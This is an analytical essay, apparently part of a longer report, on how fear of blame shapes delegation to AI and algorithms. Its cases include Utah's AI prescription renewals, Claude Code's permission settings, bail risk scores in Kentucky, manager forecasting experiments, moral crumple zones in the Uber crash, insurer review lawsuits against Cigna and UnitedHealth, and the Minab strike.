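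Critics had reasons other than blame to doubt the trial. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a fresh assessment, and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarizes a commentary noting that there was little evidence of the system's performance before launch and no plan at that time for an independent evaluation.

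Doctors have a professional interest in keeping control of prescriptions, and John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, cited "accountability" among his objections in an interview with Fortune (2026). But the gap in the evidence was real, whatever the critics' motives. The renewal system's legal status is also unsettled. Some experts think it needs FDA permission, and Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought it. The system is therefore not yet a clear case of under-delegation.

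The trial may become more informative as it grows. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Utah had pilots with four companies, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. If the companies' contracts assign liability differently while the state applies the same safety targets, researchers could compare how quickly each AI system gains autonomy.

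### Coding agents, where mistakes are easier to undo

When a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code, makes a mistake, programmers can usually restore an earlier version. Most of these mistakes never become public or get anyone fired. If fear of blame were the main reason for withholding autonomy, people would likely give coding agents a lot of autonomy.

New users of Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI developer Anthropic, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. After about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%, according to the software company Cosmic's summary of the same data. Users may have learned to trust the agent, or they may just have learned how to change the settings, since the product originally asked for approval by default.

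Anthropic concluded in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that users gave its models less freedom than the models could handle. This gap appeared in a field with little blame, so habit, default settings and the time it takes to build trust can produce at least some of it. Such a gap therefore doesn't show by itself that people are afraid of blame.

By the summer, many users had stopped treating approval as a serious check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action, such as running a command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they seem to have saved their attention for decisions that would shape the work.

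Anthropic also compared human approval with an automated check that blocks risky actions. It hired 1,053 testers for what they were told was a coding study, and at one point replaced an ordinary request with an obviously dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so programmers might be more careful at work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer sessions without interruptions. Still, the difference is so large that requiring a person to approve every command looks like a poor use of their time.

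In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for individuals and small teams. Large organizations had to opt in at first, to give their administrators time to review the change, and in October Anthropic was still planning to email them before switching their default. Fear of blame could explain this caution, since an administrator who turns the feature on may have to answer for hundreds of colleagues' mistakes. But a bad setting would also do more damage in a large organization, and a few months' delay is normal for any change to its software.

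The same problem affects the comparison with medicine. Coding agents have more autonomy than the renewal system had in its first months. Fear of blame could explain the difference, but more autonomy would be right even if nobody feared blame, because errors that people can easily reverse do less harm. Some software errors can't be reversed, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A better comparison would keep the task the same and vary only whether the employer records who allowed the agent to act.

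### Fear of blame or justified doubt

Fear of blame probably causes some under-delegation. Some doctors avoid risky patients to protect themselves, and Tse and Karimov saw managers do something similar with AI. But the evidence that fear causes under-delegation to AI is very limited. It consists mostly of consultants' impressions, a ranking of doctors' concerns and a few cases in which liability changed at the same time as other things. In Utah, justified doubt about reliability explains the delay at least as well as fear does, and in eye screening, payment may explain as much of the progress as the developer's promise.

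An experiment could much better measure how fear of blame affects the autonomy organizations give AI systems. Suppose a state gave 100 clinics the same AI system and the same evidence of its accuracy, and a public fund agreed to pay for the system's errors in 50 of them, chosen at random. A developer's or an insurer's promise to pay might be a sign of the system's quality, but the fund's would not be, because the fund would have no private knowledge of the system. If the covered clinics let the system decide 60% of cases alone and the others 40%, fear of paying for errors would account for the 20-point difference. The experiment would not capture managers' fear for their own careers, because the fund would cover only the clinics' losses. To measure that fear, the state could also pick half of the clinics at random and publish the name of the manager who chose the level of autonomy at each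 one.

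## When following the machine gives cover

Fear of blame can also make people rely on an AI system more than they think they should. A radiologist who expects jurors to punish errors made when disagreeing with the system, as they did in the experiments described earlier, may accept its finding of a problem even when the scan looks clear to her. If most reviewers reason this way, the system's output in effect becomes the final decision, although nobody chose to give it that much autonomy.

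The best evidence on this comes from American bail decisions. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to await trial or must post bail first. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which predicts whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Some of these scores come from simple checklists, much cruder than current AI systems, but the judge is in much the same position as anyone who can accept or reject a machine's advice.

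### The price of an error made against advice

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who chooses between a safe action and a risky one after receiving a recommendation. For a judge, jail is the safe action and release is the risky one. Jailing a defendant who would have caused no trouble carries a loss of *c_I*, and releasing one who then misses court or commits a crime carries a loss of *c_II*. Society and the judge both care about these losses, but the judge bears an additional loss for an error made against the recommendation. This additional loss is *Δ_II* if she releases someone the tool recommended jailing and he misses court or commits a crime, and *Δ_I* if she jails someone the tool recommended releasing and he would have caused no trouble.

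Let *p* be the judge's estimate of the defendant's risk after taking the recommendation into account. Without the extra costs, the expected cost of release is *p* × *c_II* and the expected cost of jail is (1 − *p*) × *c_I*. She releases him if the expected cost of release is no larger than that of jail, which means that *p* is at most *c_I* / (*c_I* + *c_II*). An extra cost on either error moves this threshold. The table uses invented values of *c_I* = 1, *c_II* = 4, *Δ_II* = 5 and *Δ_I* = 1.

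| Recommendation | Highest risk at which she releases | With these values | Defendant with a 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or no extra cost | *c_I* / (*c_I* + *c_II*) | 0.20 | Release |
| "Safe" (jail) | *c_I* / (*c_I* + *c_II* + *Δ_II*) | 0.10 | Jail |
| "Risky" (release) | (*c_I* + *Δ_I*) / (*c_I* + *c_II* + *Δ_I*) | 0.33 | Release |

For the defendant with a 15% risk, society's expected loss is 0.60 from release and 0.85 from jail, so the judge should release him. But if the tool has recommended jail, her own expected loss from release is 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, and she jails him. She has not misjudged his risk, because the 15% already includes anything she learned from the tool's warning. Cover therefore differs from automation bias, which would distort *p* itself.

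A recommendation to release can cause the opposite error. If the risk is 25%, jailing the defendant is slightly better for society (a loss of 0.75, against 1.00 for releasing him). The judge releases him anyway, because jailing him against the tool's advice would give her a loss of 1.50.

McLaughlin and Spiess expect *Δ_II* to be the larger extra penalty in many jobs because, as in defensive medicine, needless caution rarely gets anyone into trouble. When a judge jails a defendant, for example, nobody sees what he would have done if released.

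Following a recommendation against one's own judgment does not prove fear of blame. The extra costs could also come from ordinary loss aversion, if people measure gains and losses relative to the recommended action. A judge who feels losses 2.25 times as strongly as gains would act as if *Δ_II* were 5 in this example, even if nobody ever learned her decision.

Whatever the source of the extra penalty for overriding the tool, it discourages judges from using what they know and the tool does not, such as how the defendant answered questions in court. As the penalty grows, a judge overrides the tool only when she is nearly certain it is wrong. Suppose she would be right 80% of the time alone and the tool is right 60% of the time. If the penalty is very large, she will be right only a little more than 60% of the time, and the court would do better without a recommendation.

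McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest that the tool should sometimes give no recommendation, especially when it is unsure. The judge then has nothing to contradict, so her threshold returns to 0.20 and she uses her own information properly. If withholding a recommendation has no downside of its own, a well-chosen policy does at least as well as the better of the judge alone and the tool alone. Hiding a borderline risk score can also help, even though it removes information and would only worsen the decisions of a judge who did not fear contradicting the score.

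The remedy depends on the judge weighing mistakes as society does. If she fears the headlines after a bad release more than society fears the crime, her threshold for detention is too low when the tool makes no recommendation. A recommendation to release could then improve her decisions, as McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge. Kentucky's legislature tried something like this in 2011.

### Kentucky before and after June 2011

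In Kentucky, a court officer telephones a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, describes the case, and gets a decision in a few minutes. During the study period, the officer calculated a risk score from 12 yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, for example, and an earlier misdemeanor conviction added 2. Scores from 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard the level but not the score.

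Before June 2011, the officer could mention the risk level, but no recommendation came with it. A law that took effect that month recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for those at high risk. It also required judges to consider the risk level. A judge could still overrule the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

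The new recommendation was far more lenient than judges had been. About 90% of cases were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of all cases. To match existing practice, the cut-off would have had to be 4 points instead of 14.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the change in the law to separate two explanations of why recommendations matter. If recommendations only inform judges about a defendant's risk, the law should have had little effect, because the risk levels were already available. If they also make a mistake less damaging to the judge, leniency should have risen for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Leniency toward these defendants rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, while decisions about high-risk defendants hardly changed.

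Part of that rise could have come from judges who hadn't asked for the risk level until the law required it. Albright therefore looked at the cut-off, where defendants with 13 and 14 points are nearly alike but only those with 13 get the recommendation. Before the law, defendants just below the cut-off were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it, partly because the judge heard "moderate" instead of "high". After the law, the gap was 12.7 points, an increase of 6.2 points.

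She then estimated, from the cut-off between low and moderate risk, that judges had used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law. Correcting for the other 20% leaves an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Since judges were lenient in only 16% of cases just above the cut-off, this is a rise of 30–40%. (Some summaries, such as McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, give 50%, which comes from an earlier version of the paper.)

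A second check used people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors at all. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the label added almost no information. The share of lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright interprets these results as a fall in the judges' liability for error, meaning blame and political damage, not lawsuits. She explains in McKay's article that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". McLaughlin and Spiess's model instead describes a larger penalty for errors made against advice, but the effect on behavior can be the same. In the example above, halving *c_II* to 2 for a judge who follows a recommendation to release also raises her threshold to 0.33.

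Both versions have some anecdotal support. New York judges have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed people. Critics said, among other things, that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

The study gives strong evidence that the recommendation changed decisions, but weaker evidence that fear of blame was the reason. Some judges may have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, and others may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. If judges followed the recommendation mainly for cover, those facing a close election should have responded differently from those with safe seats. Comparing these two groups would test the explanation better than the average effect does.

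### Less cover in some counties

In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) also compared white and Black defendants, an analysis that the 2025 version omits. Before the law took effect, judges were about equally lenient to both groups at low and moderate risk. The recommendation then raised leniency by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants, even though defendants with the same risk level received the same recommendation.

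Most of this gap came from differences between judges, not from individual judges treating the two groups differently. Black defendants are concentrated in a few counties, where judges responded less to the recommendation. A judge's response was about 4 points smaller for every additional 10 percentage points of Black defendants in her caseload. Comparing defendants who had the same judge shrank the gap by about three-quarters, and the rest could have been due to chance.

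Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed counties expected the recommendation to give them less political cover. Her explanation is plausible, but those counties also differ in other ways. Once she accounted for whether a county was rural, the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant. Whatever the reason, the same recommendation led to unequal treatment because some judges followed it more than others.

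### Judges who overrule the tool

Judges often reject recommendations, which suggests that following them doesn't give complete cover. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) studied the same Kentucky law and found that the median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, overruling the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. The share of these defendants who got out of jail before trial rose from 63% to 67%, but fell below its old level within a couple of years.

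This is consistent with Albright because the two studies measure different things. Many defendants posted money bail when it was required, so dropping the requirement freed fewer people than the change in bail decisions suggests. A recommendation of leniency can also have a large effect on a judge who was rarely lenient before, even if she still rejects it in most cases.

Virginia had more discouraging results with a tool it adopted in 2002 to pick out the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent offenders, so that judges could give them probation or a shorter jail term. The share who received such a sentence went from 34% to 33%. Judges varied in how often they followed the tool's recommendations, from about 20% of the time to almost 70%.

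Stevenson and Doleac point to the judges' incentives, since voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime but may not notice when she jails a harmless person. Kentucky's judges face elections, and Virginia's depend on the legislature for reappointment. In New Jersey, where governors who supported reform appointed the judges, the jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk tool. The reform also changed many other things, so the drop is weak evidence that a tool's recommendation better protects judges from blame when the people who control their careers support it.

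Following a risk score may also give judges the least cover when they most want it. According to techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), judges told the researcher Esthappan that they often deferred to scores when a charge seemed to result from poverty or addiction, because a mistake would do their reputations little harm. Following a score probably can't protect a judge from public anger after a murder.

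Overruling a tool isn't necessarily a sign of independent judgment. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares each bail judge in a large mid-Atlantic city with how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than a coin toss.

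The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health or finances. Pressure to follow the tool would have improved most judges' decisions but worsened those of the best. The weaker judges were more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Angelova and colleagues treat this as an overreaction to a vivid event. It could equally be fear of being the next judge in the news. Fear of blame would then cause some overrides of the algorithm as well as some agreement with it.

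### Managers who want someone to blame

Bail records don't show what a judge privately believed. An experiment with managers comes closer, because the managers could see that the advice they received was bad. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch asked 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland to imagine running a business that makes walking aids. An advisor, either a human marketing expert or an AI system, forecast next year's sales, and the managers could adjust the forecast before setting production. The researchers deliberately used a forecasting method that does not suit growing sales.

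If the final forecast missed by more than 10%, the board would question the manager's competence and demand a written explanation. Some managers would not have to explain a miss if they had left the advisor's forecast unchanged, and the researchers called their advisor "blamable." The managers' pay depended partly on profit, so leaving a bad forecast unchanged could cost them money.

| Advisor | Average adjustment to the forecast | Average error of the final forecast |
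|---|---|---|
| Human, not blamable | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Human, blamable | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI, not blamable | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI, blamable | 5.99% | 16.97% |

Managers who could blame a human expert adjusted the expert's advice only about half as much as usual, and their forecasts were somewhat worse. Being able to blame an AI system did not change how much managers corrected its advice. They did not think the AI system was less competent than the human, and they treated the two alike when they could blame neither. Aschauer and colleagues conclude that managers doubted whether their superiors would accept an AI system as the culprit. The loan experiments described earlier, in which an AI partner took less of the blame than a colleague did, suggest that such doubts are reasonable.

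If the managers had just wanted to avoid writing an explanation, they should have left the AI system's forecast alone too. A more serious problem is that the groups were small. Only 23 managers had a blamable human advisor and 33 a blamable AI system, and the difference between human and AI narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). The researchers had also excluded 82 people who failed questions about the instructions. The blamable groups were much smaller than the others after these exclusions, so they may have lost a different kind of participant.

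Managers who felt comfortable interacting with the AI system seemed more willing to use it as cover against blame. They adjusted its blamable forecasts by 4.5%, compared with 6.9% among those who felt less comfortable, though this comparison is even less reliable. The AI advisor was only a written description, so an assistant that talks, answers objections and explains its forecast to the board might give more cover.

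### Buying cover from a vendor

These results may help explain which systems organizations buy, but this is an inference, because none of the studies looked at purchases. Aschauer and colleagues argue that a manager can share blame with an advisor only if the manager's superiors respect that advisor, as they would a highly regarded expert or a sophisticated system with a good record, but not a trainee or a simple statistical tool. They also suggest that a system the company imposes on everyone could give a manager a lot of cover, since the manager did not choose it.

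A well-known vendor's system would have the same kind of advantage. Suppose the head of lending can buy a famous model that wrongly refuses 250 creditworthy applicants in every 10,000, or a little-known one that wrongly refuses 200. If each error brings her 0.2 units of blame with the famous model and 0.3 with the little-known one, she would get 50 units of blame from the famous model and 60 from the other, so she buys the worse model. She would choose the better one only if each of its errors brought her less than 1.25 times as much blame as an error by the famous model.

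Herding also fits McLaughlin and Spiess's model if common practice takes the place of the recommendation. If most lenders use the same famous credit model, a lender that chooses another and fails faces the extra penalty for an error made against advice. A flaw in that model would then affect applicants at every lender that bought it, and they couldn't get a better answer by going elsewhere.

Outsourcing gives managers a person to blame, which software alone apparently does not. The managers in the experiment used a human expert, but not an AI system, to shield themselves from blame. A head of lending who thinks the same way might pay more for a consulting firm to run the model and present its results than for the model itself, even if the consultants don't make it more accurate. Public bodies have another reason to buy from outside, given the Dutch finding that citizens hold them more responsible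 for systems they build themselves.

Aschauer and colleagues expect that if an advisor keeps giving poor advice, superiors will eventually notice and blaming the advisor will stop working. The company would then replace the advisor, giving managers a new one to blame. The head of lending, for example, could change vendors after every scandal without changing how she checks the model.

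## When a human signature takes the blame

The managers in the forecasting experiment were reluctant to use an AI system as their excuse, but a manager can also have an employee approve the system's decisions and take the blame for them. Suppose one employee at the lender approves all 200 of the model's refusals each day. The letters go out almost as fast as if the model had acted alone, but each carries her name. If one refusal is wrong and reaches the newspapers, the lender can truthfully say that a trained employee approved it, and its log shows the minute she did. People will then ask why she approved it, and may never ask why the head of lending gave one person 200 files a day.

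The signature gives outsiders an individual to blame. It also lets the lender describe the refusal as a human decision, which may satisfy a law, a contract or a promise to customers. This can protect the lender even if nobody blames the employee. A fatal crash in Arizona shows how an individual can come to be blamed. The lawsuits against two American health insurers are about whether a person really made the decisions.

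### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can act like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator takes the moral and legal responsibility despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology's reputation rather than the person operating it.

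Elish distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because nobody has to plan it. The way a system divides work between people and machines can produce it. Her main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to pilots who were more used to monitoring the plane than flying it. They misread the situation and stalled the aircraft. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot has worked correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so even if the handover itself causes an accident, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

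Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant were in a similar position in 1979. They shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a critical tank, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which misled them. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

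The public doesn't always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the news coverage came nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned. She concludes that a moral crumple zone is most likely to form right after a highly publicized accident. Her comparison also suggests that operators are more likely to be blamed if they could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it. A reviewer with two minutes per file runs this risk, because after a scandal somebody will probably find a warning sign in the file.

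Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens. The operators in both accidents did make serious mistakes. She writes about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. The loan experiments described earlier give her some independent support, since participants held an employee more responsible when she worked with an AI system than when she worked with a colleague. However, in the hospital experiments, people held a hospital about as responsible when a physician had worked after the AI system as when the system had acted alone. A signature may therefore give the public a second party to blame without taking much blame off the organization.

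### The test car in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down just before the impact. As Elish recounts, the local police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

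Two months later, federal investigators described failures that the driver had not caused. The car's software had not recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic braking, but this was off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to press reports that Elish cites, the Volvo system would probably have stopped the car in time. But there was also evidence that the driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. Elish questions whether it was reasonable to give anybody the job, since decades of research show that people are bad at watching a system that rarely requires intervention and then taking over in an emergency.

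In March 2019, the county prosecutor reviewing the crash found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. That November, the National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash and sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

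The criminal case fits Elish's account well, since only the driver was charged for a failure she shared with Uber's engineers and managers. But Uber was harmed too, and the driver had the means and authority to brake. The safety board thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so her case differs from that of a reviewer who could not have found the error however hard she tried.

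How a company describes a system can also influence who gets blamed when it fails. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the people who trained it, set its permissions and chose to use it. They add that workers who quietly correct such systems can be exposed to liability. They don't measure these effects, but Elish gives an example from 2015, when Tesla promoted the abilities of its driving software while insisting that drivers remained responsible. Tesla also proposed that a driver "sign off" on each automatic lane change by operating the turn signal.

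### Doctors' signatures at Cigna

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had built a system that let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. The reporters relied on internal documents and interviews with former employees, several of them anonymous.

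The system is called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna lists the diagnoses for which it considers each test or treatment acceptable. Software compares incoming claims with the list and sends those that don't match to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna, to sign off on the denial. PxDx is much simpler than the lender's model, and Cigna (2025) denied in court that it is an "algorithm". But the question about the signature is the same whether the software checks a list or is an advanced AI system.

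According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, which is more than 70 doctors working full time for those two months. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to approve 50 denials.

Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the claim that its doctors rejected claims without examining them was "incorrect", and that PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also stressed that the reviews took place after treatment, so they affected who paid, not whether a patient received care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarizes its case, Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and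 wrote that medical directors review the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. The patients' lawyers described the same step as "superficial rubber-stamping".

Cigna's best argument may be that these claims need little review. If its policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, and a claim lists none of them, a doctor can see the mismatch at a glance. But the listed diagnoses don't always show whether a test was necessary. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. One case is weak evidence of the error rate, and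 most wrong denials would probably go undiscovered, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

The documents suggest that Cigna cared more about cost than about blame. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it had been cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would lead to over 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A full review would probably have cost more than that. If a court banned batch approvals, Cigna might therefore go back to paying such claims without review instead of reviewing them properly. That could be good for these patients.

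Cost explains why the review was so quick, but not why Cigna had a doctor sign at all. A former official who helped design the program said that he and his colleagues thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", and that the company's lawyers approved it. Rejecting claims with no doctor involved would presumably have been harder to defend.

Cigna customers sued the company in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed their main claim for benefits and removed three of the six plaintiffs, but let other claims proceed, including claims that Cigna breached its duty to act in the interests of plan members and violated the state's unfair competition law. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that he let them proceed in light of Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

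Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. The court has not yet found that Cigna's doctors failed to review claims. The next major question is whether the remaining plaintiffs may sue on behalf of everyone in the same position (class certification). In a late August *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed filing their arguments on this between October 2026 and March 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

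### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth is closer to the lender's situation, because it involves a prediction about an individual. The company's nH Predict system estimates how much care a patient needs after leaving the hospital and gives a target discharge date, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). The plaintiffs are patients who had Medicare Advantage, or those patients' families and estates. Medicare Advantage is a private alternative to the standard public insurance for older Americans. Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in a fall.

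The plaintiffs allege in their lawsuit that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to refuse care that doctors had approved. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, summarize two further allegations, that UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90% error rate and that it counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. The 90% figure needs care because an error rate based on successful appeals would cover only the denials that patients contested. If 100 of 10,000 patients denied care appealed and 90 won, the other 9,900 denials could be mostly right or mostly wrong.

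An allegation about the staff is more important for the value of a signature. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which reported that, according to internal documents, clinical employees had a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. Employees would have had almost no freedom to disagree with the prediction if managers applied the goal to each patient, but if managers applied it to each employee's average, an employee could have extended some stays as long as she shortened others.

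UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. According to Killoran and Park, the company says that nH Predict served only as a guide and that human reviewers made all the coverage decisions. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, the company again denied every allegation it did not expressly admit. Its defense and the allegation about targets could both be true. A person may have made every decision, and nearly all of those decisions may have matched the prediction because the targets gave employees a reason not to depart from it.

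The judge dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts. The company's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the case depends partly on whether they did. In this case and in Cigna's, the insurer's own commitment to human review helped the lawsuit proceed. A human signature can thus create legal risk for an organization if the person signing didn't make the decision.

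Nobody has proved that this happened at UnitedHealth. In March 2026, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left whether nH Predict was used to make coverage decisions to be resolved later in the case (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). She cited a Senate investigation's finding that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the subsidiary behind the tool, in 2019. The timing is suggestive, but UnitedHealth may have changed other policies at the same time, and we can't tell from a higher denial rate who made the decisions.

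UnitedHealth had asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases. The court refused. The March order requires the company to hand over documents on a wider set of questions:

- what the developers of nH Predict wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to supplant doctors' decisions;
- how UnitedHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about care, going back to November 2017;
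- what savings it expected from buying naviHealth;
- what its internal AI review board did to oversee the tool.

The court had not certified a class by early September 2026. Under its May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case would be ready for trial around December 2027. A September *Minute Entry* (2026) then extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence, so a trial may come later than that.

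Neither lawsuit names an individual reviewer as a defendant. In these cases, the companies have mainly used the signatures to support their claim that people decided, and legal blame has not shifted to the people who signed. Reviewers are still exposed to public blame. ProPublica published the names of three Cigna medical directors and the number of claims each had denied, although Cigna had given its directors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared cases.

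### The school strike in Minab

In war, far more can depend on a human's approval, and outsiders can learn much less about it. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, the American military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cited US officials and blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

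Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time of the Minab strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported in June 2026.

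The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. It is therefore unclear whether an AI system proposed the school as a target, what the person who approved the strike knew, or how long that person had to check. The time spent on each target can't be calculated from the rate of 1,000 a day, or one every 86 seconds, because many people could have worked on different targets at once. Amodei's statement that a human makes the final decision would be accurate whether that person investigated the target or merely approved it.

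### Why organizations ask for a signature

An organization may want a person to approve an AI system's decisions for reasons that have little to do with blame. A law or contract may require it. Applicants and patients may find a decision more legitimate if a person made it, and some respondents in the experiment about judges seemed to hold that view. A person can also explain a refusal to someone who wants to appeal, and reviewers' corrections can help the developer improve the system. Each of these motives should lead organizations to behave somewhat differently.

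| Main reason for the signature | What the organization would probably do |
|---|---|
| Law | Require approval where a law or contract demands it, and drop it elsewhere |
| Legitimacy | Tell people who decided, and let them speak to that person |
| Appeals | Record reasons that an applicant can dispute, and make appealing easy |
| Learning | Send corrections to the developer, and check whether the same errors recur |
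| Avoiding blame | Record approvals but not the time spent or the decisions overruled, and add signatures after bad publicity even if the error rate is unchanged |

These motives often overlap. An insurer that gets a doctor's signature because the law requires one is also protecting itself from liability. The more useful question is how much the insurer does beyond what it would need to show a regulator. Cigna says that its denial letters give the specific reason and explain how to appeal, and that its medical directors will overturn a denial if they receive information showing the care was necessary. This is some evidence that it takes appeals seriously. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, which suggests that appeals would correct few of the mistakes but doesn't prove that Cigna intended this.

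Which cases get the most attention could also show whether the person in charge wants to catch errors or avoid blame. Suppose the lender's model has low confidence in 20 of its 200 daily refusals. A head of lending who wanted to catch errors would have her reviewer spend most of the day on those 20. If she mainly wanted protection, she would want a signature on all 200, and might reserve careful review for applicants who had hired a lawyer or contacted a journalist. The lender's records would show the difference even if she gave the same explanation in both cases. Whatever her motive, the review could catch errors or miss them.

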